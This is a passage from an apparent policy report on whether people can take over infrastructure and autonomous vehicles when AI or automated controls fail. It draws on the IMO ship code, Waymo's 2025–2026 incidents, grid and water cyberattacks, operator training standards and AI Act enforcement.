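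The code distinguishes a degraded state from a fallback state. Each ship has an "operational envelope", which describes what it can do and under what conditions. A ship that loses one of its two radars but can still sail safely within its envelope is in a degraded state and may continue. If it then loses its link to shore in crowded water and can no longer stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers chose in advance, such as holding position or anchoring. If that fails, the company turns to a contingency plan.

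A fallback state should protect other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment as well as human life. This is broader than the driverless-car definition, which concerns the risk of a crash. A ship that anchored in the only channel into a port might be safe itself, but its owner would have to consider the ships it blocked. Companies should also be able to test the procedure for entering and leaving each fallback state. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

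Every ship must have one human master responsible for it at any time. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if other people are. Operators should always be ready to take over, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of the systems it controls. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require that independence, so the voluntary code is stricter than the binding law on this point.

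IMO also considered centres that look after several ships. If a flag state has approved a centre's operators for one ship, adding a second may require a new review. A centre with several ships needs a staffing document for each ship and a master plan that every flag state concerned has approved. Staffing has to allow for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal sailing. When an emergency alarm sounds for one ship, dedicated people should be able to take control of it until the emergency is over.

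These provisions don't set a maximum number of ships per operator, and a company could list the same standby officer in the documents for five ships. A flag state should be able to spot this in the master plan if it checks what would happen when several ships call at once. The code's legal effect is also unsettled. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, an analysis from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, notes that the code does not resolve who is legally responsible or liable.

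### Driverless cars in California

In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars, and the cars must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if their driving system fails. The DMV can restrict a permit when it finds a danger to the public. Since July 2026 a state law, AB 1777, has also required companies to keep a staffed telephone line for emergency services. When emergency officials tell a company to clear an area, it has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. This limit does not cover requests for help that the cars send to the company's own staff. A shortage of staff to answer those requests had already caused trouble in San Francisco.

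#### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco (Hoodline, 2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the city, and some stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

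When a traffic light goes dark, California drivers' fallback is to treat the junction as a four-way stop and take turns. Waymo programs its cars to do the same, but they sometimes send a "confirmation check" to a remote worker first. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. It also said that the outage had caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and that slow responses had added to the congestion. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually follow the rule, but the total could include cars that waited 20 minutes for an answer before crossing.

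Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* that the stationary cars blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, impeded emergency vehicles. Some also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that clearing such a jam may require releasing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each one separately. One staff member could tell a car to proceed while the car in front was still waiting for a response.

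Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not handle so many requests at once.

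A second possible cause is that cars lost their connection to remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile phone networks. Hiring more remote staff would not have helped a car that could not reach them. Waymo's own account emphasises the backlog, but the power cut could have both increased the number of requests and weakened the connection that carried them.

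#### Why a small shortage of helpers stops so many cars

A backlog of help requests can grow quickly. Suppose 300 driverless cars are in a blacked-out area and each reaches a dark signal every three minutes. If they request help at 5% of these signals, agents at first receive five requests a minute. Each request takes an agent one minute.

| Agents on duty | Cars standing still once the queue settles | Time each spends stopped |
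| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Fewer than 10 | Less than 2 minutes |
| 4 | About 60 | About 15 minutes |
| 2 | About 180 | About 90 minutes |

With four agents, the queue grows until 60 cars are standing still. The other 240 then send four requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer, so the queue stops growing. The problem would probably be worse on real streets, because stationary cars block others and create confusing situations that lead to more requests.

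The company might not notice beforehand that it has too few agents for a blackout, when hundreds of cars need help at once. If each car normally needed help once every five hours, 300 cars would send one request a minute and two agents would be idle half the time. Sharing agents among several cities looks even more efficient, because cars in different places usually need help at different times. Utilities that plan to borrow technicians from neighbours with the same AI system have a similar problem, because a fault in that system could affect all of them at once.

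After the blackout, Waymo began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. If such an update halved the requests in the example, four agents could manage easily. It would cost less than keeping extra agents on standby and would help even when the phone network was overloaded. But more cars would cross dark junctions without a person checking the decision, so the company would need evidence that these checks had rarely prevented a mistake.

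#### The freeway incidents of 2026

In the freeway incidents, the danger came from cars that kept going. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Separately, a car on Highway 280 tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but its cars still drove into work zones. On 11 November the DMV called this an imminent hazard to public safety and barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

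Waymo then paused its freeway rides elsewhere too. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was the second there in 2026.

A larger pool of remote helpers would probably not have prevented these incidents. A car requests help when its software detects that something is wrong. If the software classified the closed lanes as open, nothing would have triggered a request. Protection would have to come from outside the driving system, such as a live map of closures that road authorities maintain or a direct line between work crews and the company. The chlorine-dosing plant needs an independent monitor for the same reason.

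The freeway ban also put Waymo's service into a degraded mode. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets but not on freeways, so some trips take longer and others may no longer be practical. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reported that the company would continue testing with trained specialists. This reduced service disrupts passengers and other road users far less than a mass stop, because Waymo can choose a route before a passenger gets in.

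### Whom stopping protects

Stopping and waiting for a person may be an adequate fallback for the vehicle but not for its passenger. The stopped vehicle is in a good safe state on a quiet street and a poor one in a freeway lane. The passenger is probably unhurt but has not arrived. She has a fallback only if she can get out safely and continue by other means, and the San Francisco blackout disrupted public transport too.

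Stopping and waiting is not a fallback for the road network, because each stationary car takes up space that other traffic needs until it moves. A fleet of stopped taxis provides no service and also delays other traffic.

A fallback for the network would need cars that can clear a junction and park without an answer from a remote worker. It would also need an early decision to stop sending cars into the area. People can drive the remaining cars away, but this is slow. If 10 drivers each take half an hour per car, moving 60 stranded cars takes three hours.

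An earthquake could cut off both the remote workers and the drivers by taking down the phone network and blocking roads. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal that after the blackout, regulators should require some proof that the company could handle an earthquake. To be convincing, that proof would have to show how many cars get out of the way on their own when no remote worker answers and no driver arrives.

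## Manual operation in real grid and water incidents

Grid companies and water utilities have sometimes had to work without the automation they normally rely on. None of the incidents below was a failure of closed-loop AI. A conventional alarm program failed before the 2003 blackout in North America, high voltage brought down the Iberian grid in 2025, and attackers disabled controls in Ukraine, the United States and Poland. But staff had to use the same kinds of fallback they would need after switching off an AI system, so these incidents are useful evidence of when those fallbacks work.

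### Ohio, 2003: nobody knew there was anything to take over

On 14 August 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed at about 14:14. The company lost its first high-voltage line to a tree at 15:05:41, according to BTW Media's retelling of the official chronology. The grid had been within its operating limits until shortly before then. More lines failed over the next hour, until the collapse spread out of control. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) reports that the blackout left 50 million people in eight US states and Canada without power.

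According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the official investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. It didn't do so because it "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system". Its operators had nearly two hours after the alarms failed, and about an hour after losing the first line, which was more than enough time for an order that takes minutes, but they didn't detect the problem in that time.

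NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to "decisions, actions, and the failure to act" of people and organisations, including those responsible for keeping trees away from the lines, rather than to the alarm program. This seems right, since a company that had trimmed its trees, or noticed that its alarms had stopped working, could have withstood the software fault. The investigators' top recommendation was to replace the industry's voluntary guidelines with mandatory rules, which is how the NERC standards became binding.

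Of the incidents here, this one most resembles an AI system failing unnoticed. Operators who receive no alarms tend to assume that nothing is wrong, which is the omission error described earlier. An automatic test alarm every ten minutes would have revealed the fault by about 14:24, some 40 minutes before the first line touched a tree. The same test would reveal that an AI monitoring tool had crashed, but it would have to include realistic examples of faults to reveal that a tool still running had stopped recognising them.

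### Ukraine, 2015: closing breakers by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost seven 110-kilovolt and twenty-three 35-kilovolt substations for three hours from about 15:35, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's threat-sharing centre.

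The attackers also tried to stop the companies from recovering. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, they corrupted the converters that connect substation equipment to the network, wiped workstations, and flooded the companies' call centres with fake calls. The converter damage mattered most for fallback, because control room staff could no longer reclose the breakers remotely. Staff travelled to the substations and closed them by hand, which restored power within one to six hours.

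They could do this because the breakers still accepted hand operation and the substations were close enough to reach. As a rough estimate, if a crew needed 45 minutes per substation, including the drive, it could deal with four in three hours, so Kyivoblenergo would have needed eight crews for its 30 substations. At 90 minutes each, it would have needed 15 crews. A company that had cut its field staff to three crews would have needed 7.5 to 15 hours for the same work.

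The companies restored power within an evening but ran with damaged systems for much longer. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a cyber law database, records that the affected infrastructure kept running under constraints after power came back. According to OT Security Notes, the computer systems took months to recover fully.

In a January 2016 review of plans for restoring the American grid, US authorities recommended further study of what would happen if operators lost SCADA. FERC and NERC (2017), the federal energy regulator and the standards body, then carried out that study.

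### Two American water utilities

In November 2023, attackers disabled a PLC that monitored and regulated water pressure at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) records that the water authority immediately took the system offline and switched to manual operation, and that there was no known risk to the water supply. In WaterWorld's *Aliquippa, Pennsylvania suffers cyberattack on booster station PLC*, the authority's chairman said of the station, "It sent an alarm and we took control manually."

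This was a harder test than most AI failures would be in one respect, because the attackers had disabled the PLC itself, leaving only hand operation. It was otherwise easy, because an alarm at the station told staff where to go and they had only one site to run. Round-the-clock cover takes six person-shifts a day per station, as noted earlier, so losing 20 stations at once would require 120 person-shifts a day. Aliquippa's success does not show that the authority could have filled them.

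Arkansas City, a Kansas town of about 12,000 people, lost more of its automation. According to a note by the law firm Katten, *Hackers Attack Water Treatment Plant in Arkansas City Prompting Federal Investigation*, an attack detected on 22 September 2024 knocked out the control systems at the town's water treatment works. The attackers asked for a ransom. The city switched the works to manual operation, and officials said that service continued and the water was safe (Paganini, 2024, *Arkansas City water treatment facility switched to manual operations following a cyberattack*).

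Running a treatment works by hand is harder than running a pumping station by hand, because staff have to keep the water safe as well as moving. Manual operation is easier in a town the size of Arkansas City, where the plant is relatively small and the people who run it probably live nearby. The town's experience is therefore weak evidence that a regional company could run dozens of unstaffed works by hand.

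Both utilities could fall back on manual operation because their equipment allowed it. WHYY's *Cybersecurity at water utilities a national concern after Pa. water authority hacked* notes that not every water authority has a built-in manual backup. At a utility without one, the same attack on one pumping station could have caused low pressure or dry taps until someone repaired the controller.

### Iberia, 2025: too slow to prevent the collapse, but able to restart the grid

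At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. This was the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. Voltage tends to rise on lines that carry little power, and operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Spain's operators connect and disconnect these coils manually.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European transmission companies, describes why manual switching of shunt reactors was too slow. Earlier that day, operators had disconnected some reactors because oscillations on the grid had pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest by hand in time. The first large group of generators disconnected at 12:32:57. The point of no return came 21 seconds later,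 at 12:33:18, according to the panel's co-leader, Klaus Kaschnitz, in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

The reactors were only one of several causes. Some conventional power stations did too little to control the voltage, most solar and wind plants did not respond to it at all, and some protective equipment disconnected generators too early. Automatic load shedding started, but it is meant for power shortages and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

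Even so, the incident is strong evidence against requiring a person to approve every action on a grid. The panel wants generators to control voltage automatically, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* summarises the panel's message as a need to replace manual interventions with automation. Conventional automation could do this job, so the blackout is not an argument for AI in particular. But it means that manual operation is the wrong fallback for voltage control, as it is for the battery controller that acts every four seconds.

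People were far more successful at restarting the grid. Spain and Portugal had lost all of their load, 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts respectively, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how Spain began the restart with power from France and Morocco and then used its own blackstart stations. By 15:30, eight separate areas of Spain were running on blackstart stations, according to Power Peak Digest.

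Portugal had less help at first and depended on two blackstart stations. Both had failed attempts before succeeding at 16:11 and 17:26 (ENTSO-E, 2025), so the country had no working blackstart station for more than three and a half hours. A link from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up restoration. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, about 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at around 04:00, after nearly 16 hours.

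Kaschnitz called the recovery "quite rapid", which is fair for two national grids. The failed starts are still a warning. If a blackstart station, which companies keep specifically to restart the grid, can fail at the first attempt, so can a manual dosing pump that nobody has used for three years. The panel recommends more testing, which Digital Substation reports would mean a test every three years or after significant changes to a station's voltage control or protection. Testing after changes is the more useful part for AI, because a utility could test its fallback when it installs a new model instead of waiting for the next scheduled test.

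heise online reports that communication problems also arose between several distribution companies and large grid users during the restoration. Kaschnitz recommended guaranteeing telecommunications for at least 24 hours. In Spain, telephone equipment with eight hours of battery power would have stopped working about halfway through the restoration.

### Poland, December 2025: remote control lost, heat supply kept

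On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and two heating plants in Poland. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that officials later attributed the attacks disclosed in January to Russia's Federal Security Service.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the remote terminal units that distribution companies use to monitor and control the sites. At most sites, they installed corrupted software that made the units restart endlessly. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber emergency team, the companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. The substations that connect such farms to the grid are normally unstaffed, but this fallback worked without anyone having to travel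 to them.

The outcome was worse than the farms' output suggests. The distribution companies could no longer adjust the farms remotely, and if a nearby line had become overloaded, they might have had to send someone to each site. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays. A farm in that condition can deliver its full output and still be less safe than usual. However, CERT Polska found that even losing all 30 farms would not have made the grid as a whole unstable.

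The larger heating plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Its security software blocked the destructive program, so the attack did not test how staff would have run the plant without its computers.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, had to recover from a real loss of control. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers entered the plant's network at about 5:30 a.m. At around 7:00, they switched its PLCs to "stop" and locked them with a new password. The steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. By about 7:30, staff were resetting the PLCs to factory settings, which bypassed the password, and reloading control programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

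Maintenance was under way, and the staff wrongly assumed that a contractor's engineers had caused the problem by mistake. Their recovery still worked, because resetting a PLC and reloading its program works whether the cause is a mistake or an attack. As with the water plans discussed earlier, a procedure that required them to confirm a cyberattack first could have delayed them. CERT Polska needed more than three months to establish what had happened.

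Acting without a diagnosis also carried risks. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours they might have been able to stop the reloaded PLCs again. The factory reset erased the logs that would have shown what they had done. Restarting an AI controller without saving its inputs and outputs would be an equivalent mistake, because operators would then be unable to find out why it had gone wrong. Restoring the heat first was still the right choice because the town was cold.

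### The incidents compared

| Incident | What failed | What people did | Time | Service kept | What made it possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio, 2003 | Alarm system | Did not disconnect part of Cleveland area in time | Nearly 2 hours between alarm failure and runaway collapse | 50 million people lost power | A remedy existed, but nobody saw the need for it |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control of breakers | Travelled to substations and closed breakers by hand | 1 to 6 hours | About 225,000 customers lost power | Breakers that accept hand operation; crews within reach |
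| Aliquippa, 2023 | One station's PLC | Ran the station by hand | Switched over immediately | No known effect on supply | Working alarm; manual backup |
| Arkansas City, 2024 | Treatment works' control systems | Ran the works by hand | Switched over the same weekend | Supply continued | A works that staff could run by hand |
| Iberia, 2025 | Voltage control, then the whole grid | Restarted the grid in stages | About 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | None at first | Links to neighbours; blackstart stations |
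| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote monitoring and control | No action needed to keep generating | Not applicable | Generation continued | Generation that did not depend on the remote link |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | PLCs for turbine and water treatment | Reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs | Recovery began within about 30 minutes | No loss of heat or electricity to customers | Staff on hand; backups of the programs |

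People operated equipment by hand in place of its controls only in Ukraine and the two American towns. The Polish farms kept running without anyone's help. Staff at the heating plant restored the conventional automation that normally ran its steam turbine, so they did not have to run the turbine by hand for days. Both outcomes fit the earlier conclusion that conventional automation is usually the best fallback.

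### The conditions for a successful takeover

Every successful takeover needed people who could reach the equipment in time. In Ukraine, crews could drive to 30 substations in an afternoon, and in Poland, staff were at the plant when the turbine stopped. Companies often buy automation so that they need fewer such people. A waterworks that automates dosing to eliminate its night shift may still have a working manual pump, but the nearest person who can operate it at night may be an hour away.

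The equipment also has to accept commands that don't pass through the failed system, as Ukraine's breakers and Aliquippa's pumping station did. At the Polish plant, this depended on staff with physical access being able to reset the PLCs, which removed the attackers' password. Staff would lose that option if an AI vendor locked its controller to prevent tampering and kept the reset code at its own headquarters.

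Communications matter most when several places have to act together, whereas one crew at one pumping station can manage with very little contact. Restoring power in Spain and Portugal meant matching generation with demand at each step, so power stations, distribution companies and large users had to know what the others were doing. The attackers in Ukraine tied up telephone lines with fake calls. A utility should probably give its field crews a radio or a separate number that the public doesn't use.

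Staff also need accurate records. The Polish operators recovered quickly because they had copies of the PLCs' programs. If those copies had been outdated, the operators could have restarted the turbine with the wrong settings. A crew sent to an unfamiliar substation needs a wiring diagram that matches the actual wiring in the cabinet. Records are easy to neglect because mistakes in them do no harm until someone relies on them.

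A takeover can fail if even one of these conditions is missing. Suppose a company with 120 sites meets each of the four conditions at 90% of them, and the gaps fall at random. All four then hold at only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of its sites, which leaves about 41 where a takeover could fail. A manager who looked at each figure separately would see only 90% and might conclude that the company was well prepared.

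### How an AI failure could be harder

In most of these incidents, lights went out, a turbine stopped or an alarm sounded, so staff knew they had to act even when they were wrong about the cause. An AI dosing controller that keeps running but doses incorrectly gives no such signal, so staff who could easily take over might not do so until customers fell ill. The 2003 blackout, in which nobody acted in time, is the better guide to that kind of failure.

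The staff also knew how their plants worked. The Polish operators reloaded control programs containing rules that engineers had written, and those rules had been running the plant until that morning. If an AI system had run the plant for five years, the last conventional program might not suit the present fuel, pumps or demand, and the people who understood that program might have left. The longer an AI system works well, the less useful the recoveries in Poland and Arkansas City are as a guide to what would happen without it.

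These incidents were also short compared with the three months of isolation that security agencies now ask operators to prepare for. The Iberian restoration took up to 16 hours, and staff can work overtime for one night but can't keep that up for three months. The months that the Ukrainian companies spent rebuilding are a closer comparison, and knowing how many people they needed during that time would help a planner more than knowing when power was restored.

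The record probably overstates how often utilities cope. In four of the incidents (Ukraine, Aliquippa, Arkansas City and the smaller Polish plant), staff took over after attackers had disabled their controls, and all four restored or maintained service. Four successes are weak evidence, because even if three in ten utilities would fail at this, a random sample of four would contain no failures 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The sample also isn't random, since Aliquippa and Arkansas City had good reason to publicize their success, while a utility whose staff had struggled would have reason to say as little as possible.

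Some successes also go unrecorded. The smaller Polish plant's operator believed a contractor had caused its outage and reported it only for information. The public might never have heard of it if CERT Polska had not suspected a link with the other attacks that day. CERT Polska concluded that operators should report unexplained failures and disruptions as well as confirmed incidents. The Record contrasts this with the narrower reporting duties in the EU's NIS2 law.

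The same advice would suit AI systems. If an operator notices a wrong chlorine dose and switches to manual before anyone drinks the water, no serious incident has occurred, so the AI Act's reporting duty may not apply. Yet regulators would learn a great deal from a report of when the dose went wrong, when someone noticed, how many people took over and how long they ran the plant manually. A few dozen such reports, including some where the takeover went badly, would be better evidence about AI fallback than any of the incidents above.

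## Training, drills, audits and penalties: how fallback capacity is kept up and checked

A waterworks has a plan for dosing chlorine by hand once someone has written the procedure down, and a tested plan once staff have followed it and kept the water within limits. It has a maintained ability only if the staff now on shift could do the same with the current pumps, river conditions and AI model. Customers need the maintained ability, but it is the hardest of the three to inspect because staff leave, skills fade and vendors retrain their models while the written procedure stays the same. Regulators often check for a plan and sometimes for a test, but none of the main rules requires them to check that a company can still run its service with the AI system switched off.

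### Certificates and task lists

Poor training contributed to the 2003 blackout in North America, and that finding led to the present rules for control room staff. In *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), the regulator FERC proposed requiring companies to train their system operators, verify that each one can do the job, and prepare them for emergencies.

NERC's *PER-003-2*, a standard on operator credentials, allows people without a NERC certificate to do reliability work at a real-time desk only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk, who keeps ultimate responsibility. A company proves compliance with lists of desks and operators and with certificate numbers and expiry dates. These records don't show an auditor whether the operators could manage without the AI tools.

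Operators must also renew their certificates. NERC's certification programme has long required 140 to 200 hours of continuing education every three years, depending on the certificate, with at least 30 hours of simulation. This keeps operators in regular training, but they could complete the simulation hours without ever practising with a software tool out of service.

The training standard comes closer to testing ability. The regulator approved the current version in FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014). Under NERC's *PER-005-2*, companies that operate the grid in real time must do the following:

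- List their own real-time tasks that affect reliability, and review the list every year.
- Train system operators on those tasks, and evaluate the training programme every year.
- Verify "at least once" that each operator can perform each assigned task, and do so again within six months if the task changes.
- Provide emergency training on a simulator or similar technology, if a breach of the limits on their part of the grid could spread across the whole interconnection.

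The main weakness is the phrase "at least once", because an operator who passed in 2016 can still count as verified today if the task hasn't changed. The standard also sets no hours or frequency for simulator training, whereas its predecessor required at least 32 hours of emergency training every 12 months. There is a case for dropping the number, since companies can fill 32 hours with poor lessons. But although an auditor can fault a company for giving no simulator training, the auditor now has little basis for finding that it gave too little.

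An AI tool can make this weakness worse. Suppose a control centre starts using AI advice to relieve overloaded lines. The task has arguably changed, so the company verifies within six months that every operator can do it with the tool. It never has to verify again that they can do it the old way, and new recruits may learn only the new method. If 10% of operators leave each year and such recruits replace them, after five years about 41% of the staff will never have shown that they can do the task without AI.

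A company can prevent this by adding a separate task to its list, such as "relieve an overloaded line with the AI tool unavailable". It would then have to train its operators for that task and verify that each can do it. NERC recommends measurable criteria for success, such as returning the load on the system to within normal limits, and a company could add a deadline of 15 minutes. But each company writes its own list, so operators are only required to practise without AI if somebody at their company thinks to add such a task.

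The standard also leaves out many of the people who would operate equipment by hand, including field switching staff and on-site power station operators. It would not have covered the Ukrainian crews who drove to substations and closed breakers in 2015. NERC's restoration standard, EOP-005, fills a small part of this gap by requiring two hours of training every two years for field staff who have unusual duties in a blackout.

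### AI literacy is a different skill

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who use AI systems know enough about them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a requirement that it and the member states encourage AI literacy. The article was among those at issue in the 2026 amendment.

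For fallback, the choice between those versions matters less than how the Act defines literacy, as the knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks and possible harm. A water operator could understand the dosing model's training data and error rate and still not know what dose to set without it.

Article 26's duty to assign oversight to competent, trained people is more useful. A regulator could reasonably argue that operators are competent to switch off a dosing controller only if they know what to do next. But the article does not mention running the plant afterwards, so a utility could argue that operators need only be competent to oversee the system while it is running.

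In section 1.3 of their multinational guidance, CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend clear operating procedures, AI systems that document how they reach decisions, and training for staff in checking AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses.

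These are sensible ways to catch errors, but the list omits regular practice with the AI switched off, the obvious remedy for losing manual skill. An operator who compares the AI system's dose with a chlorine monitor gets practice in checking doses but not in choosing them. CISA's isolation advice includes practice in switching to manual control, but it is also voluntary. No binding rule in the AI Act or the NERC training standards expressly requires practice without AI.

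### How quickly skills fade

Little of the research on skill fade comes from control rooms. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled 189 results on many kinds of task. After more than a year without practice, people performed on average 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training, which would put an average trainee in the bottom tenth of a newly trained class. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

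Casner and colleagues found a similar difference in 2014, when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments without the usual automation. At a waterworks, the technician would probably remember how to turn the dial on the dosing pump, but she is more likely to have forgotten how to choose the right dose for muddy water.

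The most direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% of those done without the aid afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. Still, the change appeared within months, and utilities may use an AI system for years before they have to work without it.

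A trial of resuscitation training gives some idea of how much practice helps. Anderson and colleagues (2019) had hospital staff practise at different intervals for a year and then tested them:

| Practice interval | Share who performed excellently after a year |
| --- | --- |
| Every month | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 15% |

Resuscitation is a short physical skill, so a utility can't copy these intervals directly. But the results are a reason to doubt that a yearly drill is enough, particularly because a drill usually involves only the crew on duty. If a control room has six rotating crews and holds one drill a year, each crew gets a turn once every six years. With five people per crew, a half-hour monthly exercise for all 30 would take 180 staff hours a year, or roughly a tenth of one full-time job.

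### What the large drills test

GridEx is the largest grid security exercise in North America. NERC's information-sharing centre holds it every two years. The latest, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a discussion among executives the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They responded to a simulated attack by a hostile state, which included drones striking a switchyard at a nuclear power station.

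NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026, the American Public Power Association reported. The finding about drones drew the most attention. A NERC vice-president told Utility Dive that utilities may deal with drones only once they are safely on the ground, "which is often too late", because US aviation law treats them like any other aircraft. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists two more recommendations. Military bases and utilities should work out together how much reliable power the bases need, and the organisations that oversee the grid should communicate better with industry leaders in a large emergency.

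These are useful findings about coordination, but none concerns working without AI tools. As SANS explains, GridEx participants practise sharing information and following their response plans while the real grid keeps running as usual. The exercise can therefore reveal errors in a utility's plan, such as a wrong telephone number for a neighbouring company, but it cannot show how long operators take to do the AI tool's work themselves, for example if they need 40 minutes to produce a schedule that the tool produces in one.

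The organisers of GridEx could add an AI failure to the exercise with little extra work. According to *GridEx VIII New Tools More Players and Options for Every Sized Utility*, from MRO, one of NERC's regional partners, small utilities can run a shorter version with two short scenarios or a slide-based discussion, and they choose simulated events that suit their own systems. Many of them could use an event in which the dispatch tool starts recommending dangerous schedules at both control centres. The organisers have until the next GridEx in 2027 to write it.

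Other exercises use real equipment. *Connected Under Pressure*, from the US Energy Department's office for energy security (CESER), describes a drill in which organisations contact a partner through their backup communications. This tests one of the conditions on which the Iberian restoration depended. *Does practice make perfect?*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, describes Liberty Eclipse, in which a team attacks an isolated power system on an island in New York while utility staff try to detect the attack and respond.

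The island setting is necessary because, according to the paper, few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems. Liberty Eclipse shows how people cope with real breakers and real failures, but because the grid isn't their own, a utility still has to check whether its own settings, wiring diagrams and staffing would be adequate.

### Self-assessment and fines under the AI Act

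For infrastructure systems under Annex III of the AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment, and no outside body has to confirm the result. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act and declares that the system complies. It then registers the system at national level, while most other high-risk systems go into an EU database.

After that, regulators depend heavily on incident reports. Serious incidents must generally be reported to the authorities within 15 days, but a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days. The reporting duty may not cover a day-long blackout or a wrong dose that staff catch in time.

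Fines for breaching the duties of providers and deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A utility with a turnover of €10 billion could face up to €300 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a supplier with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. Member states decide whether and how far public bodies can be fined, which may matter for municipal waterworks.

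These fines are large enough to get companies' attention, but they apply only to breaches of the AI Act. Suppose a dosing controller fails and a town has no water for three days because nobody can dose by hand. The authorities could fine the supplier if it had designed the system badly, or the waterworks if it had assigned oversight to untrained staff. They could not fine the waterworks under the Act simply for having no fallback, because the Act does not require one.

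Other European laws provide a better basis for inspection. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, national authorities can inspect an operator's premises and order an audit of its resilience measures. An inspector could therefore ask for evidence that the waterworks can run without its AI system, but the directive does not require inspectors to ask.

The equivalent check on American water utilities is weaker. A utility certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has completed its emergency response plan but does not submit the plan, so the agency learns from the certification only that a plan exists.

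### NERC's audits and penalties

NERC and its regional partners have a much longer record of checking operators. They normally audit each transmission grid operator every three years. They also use spot checks, investigations, complaints, and companies' own certifications and reports. Under PER-005-2, a company must keep its training evidence for three years or since its last audit, whichever is longer.

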